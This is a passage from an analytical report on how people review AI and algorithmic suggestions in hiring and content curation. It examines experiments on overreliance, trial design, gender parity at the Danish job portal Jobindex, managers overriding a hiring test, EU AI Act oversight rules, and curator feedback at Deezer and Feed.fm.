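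His figures also fit poorly with the idea that recruiters given the better model stopped paying attention. If they had accepted all its suggestions, they would have been right 85% of the time. They were right only 74.4% of the time, so they must have overridden at least an eighth of its correct suggestions, and about a fifth if they also corrected half of its mistakes. They may have been less careful than the other group, but they lost more accuracy by overriding a model that was better at the task than they were.

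Dell'Acqua's theory assumes that a recruiter who spends effort $C$ checking a candidate is then certain to be right. She checks only if the probability that the candidate is good lies between $C$ and $1-C$. If $C$ is 0.1, for example, she accepts the model's suggestion whenever it leaves her more than 90% sure. She checks everyone if the model is useless and doesn't need to check anyone if it is perfect, so her accuracy is lowest somewhere in between. Dell'Acqua assumes certainty to keep the mathematics simple and argues that the tension between the model's quality and the recruiter's effort remains without it. In the experiment, however, checking was far from certain to help, since unaided recruiters were wrong on more than a quarter of the applications.

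The more experienced recruiters did better than the others with the 75% model but worse with the 85% and perfect ones. They were more inclined to override the model's suggestions, which helped only when the model was often wrong. Recruiters sometimes overrode even the perfect model, which was always a mistake.

### The average across a hundred experiments

Single experiments of this size can mislead, so reviewers pool them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, the review that found human augmentation but no synergy, drew on 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, where it originated. The studies were published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library, so most of the systems were older than today's language models.

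Martech Zone, a marketing website, quotes the average difference between a person and AI working together and the better of the two alone as −0.23 standard deviations. It then describes the combination as worse than "either working alone", but the figure compares it only with the better of the two. By Collins's estimates, Dell'Acqua's recruiters did better with the 85% model than without it, but worse than the model alone. A result like that counts against the combination in the review, even though the recruiters improved.

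The results behind the average also differed by kind of task. MIT Sloan (2024) reported that combinations often fell short when people had to decide something and showed more promise when they had to create something. The review's findings are therefore more encouraging for using a model to help a newsletter editor write introductions to articles, which is a creative task, than for using one to help her select the ten articles, which is a decision.

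Combinations also did better where people outperformed the AI alone. This agrees with the theory of Donahue and colleagues, in which a person gains from a somewhat weaker algorithm more easily than an algorithm gains from a weaker person. An old result may therefore not hold for newer models. An editor who outperformed the models of 2022 may have gained from their advice, but if a newer model outperforms her, the same procedure could give worse results than that model alone. The later review of generative AI by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that combinations fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The two reviews cover different experiments, so the larger figure does not show that combinations have become worse.

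### Measuring overreliance and trying to reduce it

Overreliance and underreliance need separate measurements, because one remedy can reduce the first while increasing the second. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, define overreliance as the share of the model's wrong suggestions that a person ends up agreeing with, and underreliance as the share of its right suggestions that the person ends up disagreeing with. For yes-or-no decisions, these correspond to the quantities in the condition for useful review:

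$$\text{overreliance} = 1 - c, \qquad \text{underreliance} = f$$

In the used-car experiment with GPT-5.1, overreliance was therefore 56.2% and underreliance 32.2%.

Neither measure shows that the suggestion caused the decision, because a person and a model can make the same mistake independently. Li and colleagues allowed for this by including a group that never saw the suggestions and counting how often its decisions matched the model's mistakes.

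The participants, recruited through Prolific, made judgments about people rather than curating. Some used seven facts about a person to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Others used eight facts about a defendant to judge whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. Suggestions came from a random forest, a prediction program that combines many decision trees, and were right 76% of the time for income and 62% for reoffending. GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of how each fact might have led to the suggestion. It had no access to the random forest's workings, so its analyses gave plausible reasons rather than the real ones.

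In their first experiment, Li and colleagues compared participants who saw only the suggestion, those who also saw the analyses one at a time in random order, and those who saw the suggestion with all the analyses at once. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, overreliance or underreliance on either the income task (134 participants) or the reoffending task (150 participants). Li and colleagues suggest that a full set of analyses was too much to take in and that a random order could make the useful ones easy to miss.

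For the second experiment, they built software to choose which analyses to show. It works in four steps:

1. It predicts what the person would decide without help, based on other people's unaided decisions.
2. It combines that prediction with the random forest's suggestion to form a "target decision", which should be more accurate than either.
3. It estimates, from how earlier participants reacted, which analysis would do most to move the person towards the target.
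4. It shows that analysis, records whether the person agrees with it, and repeats the process until no remaining analysis is likely to help.

This time, 447 people judged income and 397 judged reoffending. On both tasks, overreliance was lower with the selected analyses than with every other way of presenting the suggestions. Underreliance was not significantly lower than in the other groups that saw suggestions. Accuracy was significantly higher than with the plain suggestion on the income task, but not on the reoffending task. Participants read about three analyses per income case, compared with nearly five when the order was random. In a further test that fixed the number of analyses, the selected ones still led to better decisions, so reading fewer analyses does not alone explain the gain.

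The software steered people toward a target decision through the analyses it showed them. On the income task, 66% of the first analyses it showed supported the random forest's suggestion when the target matched that suggestion, but only 5% did when the target differed. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to turn decisions against a group of people. The method can also promote reasons that a curator ought to ignore. One of the three analyses the software used most to support a prediction of high income was that the person was male, and a recruiter who accepted that reason would be discriminating.

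The experiment has no group in which the target decision is used without a person. If the target is more accurate than the people it steers, the operator could use it directly, and the person would add only formal approval. If it is less accurate, the software will sometimes persuade people to abandon correct decisions. A newsletter would have trouble even starting, because the method needs hundreds of past cases with known right answers to determine which way to steer people.

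### Deciding first, or choosing from a few options

A simpler remedy is to ask the curator to decide before she sees the suggestion. She can then weigh her own judgment against it, and researchers can see which decisions the suggestion changed.

Suppose an editor marks 200 articles as suitable or unsuitable and gets 160 right. The model disagrees with her on 50 of them, and it is right on 30 of those and wrong on 20. If she switches to the model's answer on 20 of the 30 it got right and 5 of the 20 it got wrong, she ends with 175 right. This is complementarity, because she would have got 160 alone and the model would have got 170. If she accepted the model's answer every time, she would also get 170. She doesn't reconsider the ten articles that both got wrong, because the model agrees with her on them.

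A curator who decides before seeing the model's suggestions has to judge all 200 articles herself, so this method suits an interview list better than a daily newsletter. An operator could ask for a first decision on a random tenth of the items, to learn at least how often the suggestions change her mind and in which direction.

A prediction set keeps more of the saving in time. The model gives the person several options instead of one answer, and offers more of them when it is less certain. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to answer $y$ for case $x$, the set contains every answer above a threshold $t$:

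$$S(x) = \{\,y : p(y \mid x) \ge t\,\}$$

The operator sets $t$ using past cases with known answers, so that the set includes the right answer in, for example, 95% of them. With a standard correction for the number of past cases, this rate also holds on average for new cases of the same kind. A recruiter who has to file each job seeker under one of ten occupations may see one option for an obvious case and four for a confusing CV.

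If she must choose from the set, she can be right at most 95% of the time. Suppose she is right 80% of the time when she can choose from all ten occupations. The sets then help her if she picks the right occupation more than 84% of the time when the set contains it ($0.80 / 0.95 \approx 0.84$). That is plausible when the set removes occupations she tends to confuse with the right one. If she may choose outside the set, she can get some of the remaining 5% right, but she can also pick the wrong occupations that the set had removed.

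The 95% is an average over everyone, so it could mean 99% for five sixths of the job seekers and 75% for the rest. An operator who uses prediction sets in recruitment should therefore check the rate for each group. The method also requires a single right answer, such as an occupation code, so it can't be used for tasks like choosing a playlist.

### What a sound trial compares

A trial of an assistant needs results for the person alone, the model alone and the two together. Comparing the combined result with the other two shows whether the model helped the person and whether the person improved on the model. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the change from 72.3% to 74.4% would have looked like a modest success if he had not known the accuracy of his better model.

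| Study | Who decided | Person alone | Model alone | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | 528 online participants | Yes, always in the first round | Bias set in advance | None, as four candidates were about equal |
| Dell'Acqua | 181 recruiters | Yes, a separate group | About 75%, about 85% or 100% right | Measured mathematical ability |
| Li and colleagues, second experiment | 844 online participants | Yes, a separate group | 76% or 62% right | Recorded income or reoffending |

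Measuring how well the model does alone may take little extra work. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, recommend running the algorithm even on the cases where people do not see its suggestions, and storing its output. Researchers can then score those suggestions if the right answers are known.

Wang and Baiocchi stress that an assistant acts on one person while its effect shows up in another, as when a doctor sees an alert and a patient gets better or doesn't. A newsletter's assistant acts on the editor, but the outcome is how readers respond, so a trial that only counts how many suggestions the editor accepts misses the outcome. To measure it, the operator could send each third of the readers a different list: one made by an editor alone, one by the model alone, and one by an editor with the model. Different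 editors should make the first and third lists, because an editor who has seen the model's ranking cannot forget it. Clicks would then show which list readers opened most, although an editor may have had good reasons for including an article that few people clicked on.

### How behaviour changes with repeated use

An editor may react differently to the hundredth suggestion than to the first. She may learn where the model is weak, stop reading the articles it rates highly, or start ignoring it after too many poor suggestions. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes at all. More than half of the 274 trials were in medicine.

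They define four effects, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a newspaper company measures the share of good picks by four groups of editors on day 60 of a trial. Editors who have never had the assistant score 70%, and those who first get it that day score 78%. Editors who have had it for all 60 days score 73%, and those who had it for 59 days and lose it on the last score 66%.

| Effect | Comparison | Result |
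|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use today against never | +8 points |
| Habituation | Use throughout against first use today | −5 points |
| Global | Use throughout against never | +3 points |
| Skilling | Use until yesterday against never | −4 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation. A one-day trial would measure a gain of 8 points, but the newspaper would keep only 3. The skilling effect suggests that its editors have also become worse at working alone, which would matter if the system failed.

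Many trials randomize whether the person sees a suggestion separately for each case. This works badly if people change with use, because the cases without suggestions come from people who have already adapted to having them. In the example, such a trial might compare 73% with 66% and find a gain of 7 points, more than twice the true gain. Assigning each editor to one condition throughout the trial avoids this mistake but cannot separate the immediate effect from habituation.

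Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge", in which some people always have the assistant and some never do. Others get it at staggered dates, and a last group starts with it and loses it at staggered dates. Researchers can then measure all four effects, but with less precise estimates from the same number of people. A newsroom with three editors could not run such a trial, but several newspapers or recruitment firms might be able to run one together.

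Their mathematics applies to an algorithm that stays the same throughout and recommends a single action. It doesn't cover a language model that its supplier updates every few months, though they argue that the same ideas apply. They also assume that one person's use of the assistant does not affect another person's decisions. This assumption would fail if editors at neighbouring desks complained to each other about the model.

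None of the three experiments in the earlier table lasted long enough to test how people adapt over weeks. Wilson and colleagues' participants saw three lists with suggestions. In Li and colleagues' second experiment, participants judged 15 cases in about nine minutes. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had a model's help with 40 applications in a session of about an hour. They worked faster in the second half of the final 32 applications than in the first, but were hardly any less accurate.

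### From test participants to working curators

People screening résumés for the first time may have little confidence in their own judgement and so may follow suggestions more readily than recruiters would, but the evidence on this is thin. Hiring experience did not predict how Wilson and colleagues' participants chose, but participants most often reported having only a small amount. Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters overrode suggestions more, and whether that helped depended on the model. Professional experience therefore does not guarantee good use of suggestions, and these studies do not support the assumption that recruiters are immune to a biased shortlist.

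Tasks with known answers also leave out much of what curators do. Dell'Acqua could score his recruiters because he told them to consider only mathematics. A working recruiter also weighs whether someone would stay in the job or get on with the team. Nobody can look up the right answers to these questions, so researchers cannot score her overrides as correct or mistaken in the same way. They could ask several experienced recruiters to rate the final choices without knowing who made them, which would measure the raters' collective opinion.

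The participants also had little information that the model lacked. Li and colleagues' participants saw the same few facts as the random forest, and Dell'Acqua built both his applications and his models from the same survey. A newsletter editor may have information that the model lacks, such as that a source has withdrawn a quotation or that a rival ran the story last week. Participants in these experiments could not override the model on such grounds, so the results probably understate what a well-informed curator can add.

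Other differences work in the opposite direction. The participants had short sessions, attention checks and, in some cases, a bonus for accuracy. An editor approving a list at the end of a shift has none of these, and her employer rarely tells her which choices were wrong. Dell'Acqua's recruiters received that feedback on 12 applications before the ones that counted.

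## Evidence from the records of working services

A working service can record its curators' choices for years, while an experiment may last only an hour. Such records show what recruiters do in their ordinary work with real job seekers. But they lack random assignment, so if recruiters consult a shortlist only for certain kinds of jobs, a difference in the results may come from the jobs rather than the shortlist.

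Recorded behaviour can also be hard to interpret. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) warn that clicks and applications combine the effects of exposure, preference and qualification. A recruiter may pass over a nurse because she is unsuitable, or because her CV appeared on page nine of the results.

Evidence about human review comes from records of recruiters at a Danish job portal, managers at 15 firms and listeners on a French music service. None of the systems they used was a generative language model.

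### How recruiters work at Jobindex

Jobindex is Denmark's largest job portal and also a recruitment agency. For each vacancy, one of its recruiters looks for suitable people in a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contacts about 15 to 25 of them. The search results hide names, photos, dates of birth and gender.

In 2023, Jobindex added a recommender based on a cross-encoder, a model that reads a job advertisement and a CV together and scores how well they match. The model outputs only the score, with no written explanation. Jobindex trained it on job seekers' replies to earlier messages from recruiters.

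For each job, the model gives the recruiter a shortlist of 100 recommended people. She can review or skip this list before searching the database herself by keyword, location, education and other filters. She may contact people from either source, so the shortlist does not limit her choices.

Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months, from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters checked the shortlist for 37,070 of these jobs and skipped it for 21,695. On average, recruiters viewed about 106 CVs and contacted 23 people per job, almost 1.35 million contacts in total. Of the two researchers, only Kaya, who works at Jobindex, had access to the data.

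### The parity ratio

Kaya and Bogers wanted to know whether women were as likely as men to be among the people contacted. They used the conditional demographic parity ratio, which divides the women's chance of selection by the men's:

$$\text{CDP ratio} = \frac{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{woman}, Q)}{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{man}, Q)}$$

$Q$ is the group of people being compared, for example everyone qualified for the job. If recruiters contact 10% of the available men and 8.54% of the available women, the ratio is 0.854. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and a ratio above 1 means women are more likely to be selected.

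American hiring guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Kaya and Bogers show this threshold for illustration and do not claim that it suits Denmark.

Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in September 2021, so Kaya and Bogers inferred it from first names where necessary. In their tests, the method inferred a gender for 94.5% of people and was nearly always right when it did. They found the same trends when they used only people who had stated their gender.

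They calculated the ratio for each month and averaged the 27 results. For the algorithm, they took its top picks for each job, matching the number of people the recruiter had contacted. This imitates a service that contacts the top picks automatically. The ratio was 0.699 for these picks and 0.642 for the full lists of 100, which were less balanced.

| Candidates | Shortlist skipped | Shortlist checked, all candidates | Checked jobs: from the shortlist | Checked jobs: found by later search |
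|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed | 0.687 | 0.734 | 0.650 | 0.754 |
| Clicked | 0.693 | 0.783 | 0.743 | 0.792 |
| Contacted | 0.813 | 0.854 | 0.791 | 0.876 |

Recruiters who worked alone reached 0.813, and those who also checked the shortlist reached 0.854. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is "more than the sum of its parts" and that checking the shortlist made the later searches fairer.

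If the database held equal numbers of men and women, these ratios would mean that 100 contacts included about 41 women with the algorithm alone, 45 with recruiters alone and 46 with both. Most of the improvement over the algorithm alone comes from having a recruiter. Checking the shortlist adds roughly one woman for every 80 people contacted, or one for every three or four jobs.

### An error in the reported difference

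The paper's text gives the difference between combined and human recruiting as 0.063, but the figures in its table give 0.854 − 0.813 = 0.041. The paper also reports, correctly, a difference of 0.063 between people found by later search in the checked jobs (0.876) and people contacted when the recruiter skipped the shortlist (0.813).

The two comparisons have different significance levels in the text, below 0.05 for the combined process and below 0.01 for the later searches. Kaya and Bogers may therefore have run both tests correctly and copied only the difference into the wrong sentence. Even so, a reader who relies on the text will think the advantage of the combined process was about 50% larger than it was.

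### Which jobs did recruiters check?

Recruiters chose which shortlists to check, often based on how difficult the job seemed and which sector it was in. The jobs they checked may therefore have attracted a different mix of men and women from the jobs they skipped.

The mix of jobs matters because, for their main results, Kaya and Bogers defined $Q$ as everyone whose CV was online that month, whatever their occupation. Despite its name, the "conditional" ratio therefore compares all women with all men. Suppose the whole database had equal numbers of men and women, and a recruiter contacted men and women within each occupation at the same rate. The ratio would be about 0.23 for an electrician job, where men own 81.3% of the CVs in the category, and about 2.4 for a nursing job, where women own 70.5%. A group with fewer electrician jobs and more nursing jobs will therefore look fairer even if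 every recruiter behaves identically.

The algorithm's own picks can be used to check for this, because it scored candidates the same way whether or not a recruiter later looked at the list. Its top picks had a ratio of 0.710 in the checked jobs and 0.699 in all jobs, which implies about 0.68 in the skipped jobs after weighting by the number of jobs. This gap of 0.03 between checked and skipped jobs existed before any recruiter had looked at a candidate, and is about three quarters of the 0.041 difference Kaya and Bogers found between the two ways of working. For the full lists of 100, the same calculation gives a gap of almost 0.05.

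Recruiters raised the ratio by about 20% over the algorithm's top picks for the same jobs, both when they checked the shortlist (from 0.710 to 0.854) and when they skipped it (from 0.68 to 0.813). This estimate is rough, because an average of monthly ratios does not split exactly by number of jobs, but it gives little sign that checking the shortlist made recruiters fairer. The records better support the finding that, in both groups, the people recruiters contacted were more evenly balanced than the algorithm's top picks.

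Kaya and Bogers could test this further with their existing data by comparing checked and skipped jobs within the same occupation. A firmer answer would require Jobindex to hide the shortlist for a random half of its jobs.

### What happened after the shortlist

The ratio was highest, at 0.876, for people recruiters found after checking the shortlist. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the shortlist inspired or influenced recruiters, but they could not determine how.

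A simpler explanation is that the later searches found the people the shortlist had left out. Suppose ten men and ten women are suitable for a job, and the shortlist includes six of the men and four of the women. The recruiter contacts all ten, then searches the database and finds the other four men and six women. Her search has a ratio of 1.5, although she treated everyone alike and contacted equal numbers of men and women overall. If a shortlist favours men, a thorough search afterwards will tend to favour women because more of them remain.

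The combined ratio of 0.854 is much closer to 0.876 than to 0.791, which suggests that only about a quarter of the people contacted in these jobs came from the shortlist and the rest came from the later searches. What Kaya and Bogers call human and AI recruiting was therefore still mostly manual searching.

Recruiters corrected the shortlist to some extent. The ratio was 0.650 among the people they viewed on it and 0.791 among the people they contacted from it, so once a recruiter had viewed her, a woman on the shortlist was about 22% more likely than a man to be contacted. The corresponding figure for recruiters who skipped the shortlist was 18%. In the résumé-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, participants largely copied the bias of the suggestions.

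Kaya and Bogers think that closer attention to the candidates makes the selection fairer, perhaps because recruiters want a diverse list. But the search results hid gender, so recruiters would have had to infer it from the rest of the CV. Alternatively, the women who reached the shortlist may have been better qualified on average. If the algorithm recommends a woman only when her CV fits especially well, a recruiter who cares only about fit will choose more of the women on the shortlist.

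The ratios for the checked jobs rose over the 27 months, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters learned to use the shortlist better. However, the ratio for the algorithm's own lists in those jobs also rose, and Jobindex never retrained the model during the study. Recruiters' skill cannot explain this second rise, but a change in the jobs or in the CVs on file could explain both.

Differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio. Their shared search software may be one reason.

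### Fair contact and good matches

Kaya and Bogers also calculated the ratio of women's contact rate to men's within each occupational category. Female electricians were contacted at 59% of the rate of male ones, so the overall imbalance does not come only from the mix of jobs. Men were overrepresented in about 85% of the 87 categories, including some where most of the CVs belong to women, such as nursing (0.87) and childcare (0.73). In executive management, where three quarters of the CVs belong to men, women were contacted at a higher rate than men (1.39). The paper does not split these figures by whether recruiters checked the shortlist.

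Even a job category does not show who is qualified. Two electricians may differ in experience, certificates and willingness to travel, and a fair recruiter should take these differences into account. If these traits are unevenly spread between men and women, a ratio of 1 may not be the fairest result.

The parity ratio also doesn't measure whether the contacted people suited the jobs. A recruiter who wrote to 23 people at random would get a ratio near 1. The job seekers' replies are the closest thing to a measure of quality in the records. Of those contacted, 14.86% replied positively, 13.67% replied negatively, and 71.47% did not reply.

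Jobs with more balanced lists had slightly more positive replies. The correlation was 0.067, so the balance of the list accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in replies. This is some evidence that fairness did not reduce interest, but a positive reply shows only that the job seeker liked the job, and the employer may still have rejected them. Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired, so the study cannot show whether human review improved hiring.

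### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) uses records that follow workers after they are hired. The data cover 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of simple service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover was a constant problem. Of the workers who had left, half did so within 99 days, despite weeks of training.

The firms introduced an online test with questions about computer skills, personality, reasoning and situations at work. An algorithm scored the answers based on which had predicted good performance in the past, and rated each applicant green for high potential, yellow for moderate or red for low. Managers who recommended people for hiring saw the colour alongside the CV and interview, and could overrule it.

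The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, which let Hoffman and colleagues compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed in the job about 25% longer.

They then looked at how often each manager overruled the test. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red one while a yellow or green one did. Some managers had more opportunity to make exceptions than others, so the researchers divided by the largest number possible:

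$$\text{exception rate} = \frac{\text{exceptions made}}{\text{most exceptions possible}}$$

Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two places. A manager who hires one green and one yellow makes four exceptions, because she chose the yellow over four greens. The most she could have made is 16, by hiring both reds ahead of all eight others. Her exception rate is therefore 4/16, or 25%, close to the average of 22% in the data.

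Compared with other managers at the same location, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired workers who stayed about 6% to 7% less time. The test also helped less where exceptions were common. It lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a location one standard deviation above it.

These managers may have made exceptions to get more productive workers, even if those workers stayed for less time. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers and found no sign that exceptions raised it.

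Another possible explanation is that the green applicants had turned the job down. The records contain hires but not job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one refused would appear to have overruled the test. The result held when the researchers considered only cases with at least as many green applicants as places, where this is less likely but still possible.

They also compared people hired as exceptions with better-scoring applicants who were passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though this estimate is uncertain. Yellows and greens stayed about 12% and 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. This comparison may favour the test, because it leaves out passed-over applicants whom no manager ever chose to hire.

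The evidence suggests that many exceptions came from mistakes or personal preferences rather than useful knowledge about the applicant. It does not show that every exception was wrong or that a firm should forbid them. A manager who makes two exceptions a year may have excellent reasons for both, and Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that some managers probably know things the test misses.

### Why the hiring results can differ

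At Jobindex, human choices gave a more balanced result than the algorithm's. In the 15 firms, results tended to be worse when people departed more from the algorithm's advice. Both findings can be right because they concern different questions.

The two studies differ most clearly in the outcome they measured. Jobindex's recruiters contacted women and men more evenly than the algorithm did, but nobody knows how long the people they found stayed in a job. When managers in the 15 firms overruled the test more, the people they hired left sooner, but the study does not measure whether the managers hired women and men more evenly. A recruiter could do better than a model on one measure and worse on the other.

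The algorithms were also designed for different purposes. The hiring test was built to predict performance in one job, and researchers judged the managers on a closely related outcome. Jobindex's model learned from job seekers' replies and was not designed to balance men and women. It is easier for a person to improve on a model at something it was not designed to do.

The information a person sees about candidates also matters. A manager who interviews an applicant may learn that he is unusually reliable, but may also favour him because they share a hobby. Jobindex's recruiters worked from search results without names or photos, so they had less private information and fewer opportunities for favouritism. Their decisions were also less final. A recruiter who contacts 23 people can include several doubtful ones, while a manager with one place has to reject someone else to make an exception.

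Finally, the two studies made different comparisons. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who overruled the test more or less often, so we cannot tell from their study what happened to the people chosen against the test by managers who rarely overruled it. Kaya and Bogers compared whole ways of working, and most of the people contacted in the combined process did not come from the shortlist. Neither study measured what share of wrong suggestions people corrected or what share of right ones they spoiled, which requires known right answers like those in Dell'Acqua's experiment.

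A recruitment firm could collect the missing evidence by recording the shortlist, the recruiter's choices, her reasons for departing from the list, the employer's decision and how the new worker did in the job. It would still learn little about the people nobody contacted unless it also wrote to a few chosen at random from lower down the list.

### What EU law will require

The European Union will soon legally require human review for many recruitment systems. The AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, and the European Commission's *Employment* page lists automated job matching and ranking tools as an example. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, according to *Employment Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines.

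Article 14 of the Act sets out what the people who oversee such a system must be able to do. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets it out, the supplier has to design the system so that they can, as appropriate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic suggestions
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
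- intervene or stop it

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other uses on the same list.

Article 14 requires that a recruiter can override the system, but sets no target for how often those overrides should be right. The managers in the 15 firms could overrule the test, and those with the most overrides hired people who left sooner. An employer who wants oversight to improve hiring therefore has to measure the results of overrides as well as allow them.

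### Editors and algorithms at Deezer

Human and algorithmic selection have long coexisted in music. In *Follow the guides*, Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021) examined a year of listening records from 2019 for 8,639 paying subscribers to Deezer, a French streaming service. The records contain about 51 million plays and show how each listener reached each song. One of the researchers, Moussallam, worked for Deezer.

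Villermet and colleagues divided the plays into three kinds. About 79% were of songs that listeners found themselves, through search, favourites or their own playlists. Another 14% came from algorithmic recommendations, such as a personalised automatic mix, and 7% from playlists made by Deezer's editors. The editors had no language model to assist them and no shortlist from the algorithm, so the study compares two separate sources of recommendations, not curators with and without an assistant.

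To measure popularity, the researchers ranked artists by number of plays and split them into four groups with about the same number of plays each. The most popular group contained 73 artists, and the least popular more than 166,000. The editors' playlists favoured the most popular artists. Judging from the published shares, the top 73 artists received about 31% of plays from editors' playlists, 26% of plays that listeners chose themselves and 16% of plays from algorithmic recommendations.

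The same tendency appeared among listeners with very different habits. Even for people who mostly chose their own music, the artists they heard through editors' playlists were more popular than those they heard through the algorithm. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects who uses editors' playlists. But listeners chose when to use each source, and someone may turn to an editor's playlist when she wants familiar hits for a party.

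A language model might not have corrected the editors' preference for famous artists, since GPT-4 favoured a narrow range of items in Mehta's test. The Deezer records cannot show whether it would have, because they cover an older kind of algorithm.

Human curation also varied widely. Villermet and colleagues compared Deezer's listeners with 39 French radio stations, whose staff are curators too. Most stations repeated songs more than the listeners did. But France Musique and FIP, two publicly funded stations with broad musical programmes, repeated songs less than any of the study's four groups of listeners. Playing hits is an editorial policy that a station can change, and a curator with a different brief may choose very different music.

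People who relied almost entirely on their own choices repeated songs the most, while those who made even moderate use of either kind of recommendation listened to more variety. Within each group, people explored more widely through the sources they used less. Villermet and colleagues therefore argue that recommendations do not affect diversity in the same way for every listener.

Like the parity ratio, popularity is a poor measure of quality. An editor who includes a famous song may have judged correctly that most people will enjoy it, and an obscure song may be obscure because it isn't very good. The researchers discarded plays shorter than 30 seconds as probable skips, so their figures describe what people listened to rather than everything they were offered.

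## Reports from music services, newsrooms and an encyclopedia

Operators also describe their own systems in papers, interviews and announcements. These accounts often explain how curators and engineers work together, which is hard to learn from click records. But an operator decides what to measure and what to publish, and usually wants the system to look good.

### Four curators at Feed.fm

Feed.fm, a company in San Francisco, supplies licensed music to other companies' apps. Sandler, who works for Feed.fm, reports in *Nearest but Not Dearest* (2026) how four of its professional curators helped correct its recommender.

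A listener can start a station from a song, called the seed, and the recommender then looks for songs that sound like it. It relies on LAION-CLAP, a model that turns each recording into an embedding, in this case a list of 512 numbers. The recommender compares two embeddings $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

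LAION-CLAP is not a generative language model. Feed.fm does use a small language model to break listeners' typed requests into keywords, but that model did not affect the results, because the curators judged only songs that the recommender had found from a seed.

The main source of feedback for Feed.fm's recommender is its curators' verdicts. Unlike most music services, it does not learn from what listeners skip, because skips and likes come in small and uneven numbers from many different apps.

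Each round used 400 seeds drawn at random from the catalogue, and each curator took about 100 of them. The recommender returned the three nearest songs for each seed, so a round had 1,200 judgements. The curators accepted or rejected each song and gave one reason for every rejection. They used these rejections to correct the system afterwards, rather than approving songs before listeners heard them. This matches the correction loop, one of the five divisions of work described at the start.

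In the first round, they rejected 458 songs, or 38.17%.

| Reason for rejection | Songs | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 168 | Sound |
| Tempo | 52 | Sound |
| Mood | 33 | Sound |
| Holiday music | 68 | Context |
| Wrong language | 67 | Context |
| Explicit, not popular, for children, lyrics or devotional | 34 | Context |
| Other | 36 | Unclear |

A context fault is one that comparing the sound of songs cannot reveal. In one case, a modern electro-funk seed brought up a Christmas standard with a similarity of 0.79. The two songs had similar warm horns and grooves, so the embedding matched their sound correctly, but the Christmas song was still unsuitable.

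Similarity only weakly predicted which songs the curators would accept. It averaged 0.897 for accepted songs and 0.881 for rejected ones. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected song, the accepted song has the higher similarity about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Feed.fm therefore couldn't solve the problem by requiring a higher similarity, since that would also remove many good songs.

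### From a rejection to a correction

What happens to a rejected song depends on the curator's reason:

1. If the reason is a context fault, the case joins a queue for the filter, a set of rules that removes songs before the recommender ranks them.
2. Staff look for patterns in the queue and update the rules. If songs from one supplier keep turning up in the wrong language, they check that supplier's language tags. If curators reject holiday songs out of season, they review the seasonal tags.
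3. If the reason is a fault of sound, software builds training examples from three songs: the seed, a song that the curator accepted for the same seed, and the rejected song.
4. These examples train a "reweighting head", a small addition to the model that adjusts the embeddings so that the accepted song ends up closer to the seed than the rejected one.

The head multiplies each embedding by a table of 512 × 512 numbers and rescales the result. Training changes the table to reduce this penalty, where $d$ is the distance between two adjusted embeddings, $s$ is the seed, $n_+$ the accepted song and $n_-$ the rejected one:

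$$\text{loss} = \max\big(0,\; d(s, n_+) - d(s, n_-) + 0.2\big)$$

Suppose the accepted song is 0.50 away from the seed and the rejected one is 0.45 away. The penalty is 0.25, so training pulls the accepted song closer and pushes the rejected one away. Once the rejected song is at least 0.2 further away than the accepted one, the penalty is zero and the example no longer affects training.

The table has about 262,000 adjustable numbers, but the curators' verdicts produced only a few hundred examples. With so little data, a model can easily memorise the examples without learning anything general. Sandler therefore started the table close to one that changes nothing and added a penalty for moving far from it.

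The method also teaches the head nothing when a curator rejects all three songs for a seed, because every example needs an accepted song. Those are the seeds on which the recommender did worst. Feed.fm could fix this by asking the curator to name one song that would have suited the seed.

According to Sandler, a group of filter rules takes days of work, while training the head takes weeks. A new rule also applies to every way of finding music on the service, including typed requests. This saves work, but it means a bad rule affects all of them too. "Not popular" is one of the reasons sent to the filter, and a strict rule based on it could hide little-known artists from every listener, though only eight rejections were for that reason. Sandler warns that uneven use of the categories could disadvantage less common languages and cultural traditions, and recommends checking the results for such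 effects.

### How much of the drop came from the curators' feedback?

About a month later, with the new rules and the head in place, the curators judged another 1,200 songs and rejected 346, or 28.83%.

| Kind of fault | First round | Second round | Fewer rejections | Share of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
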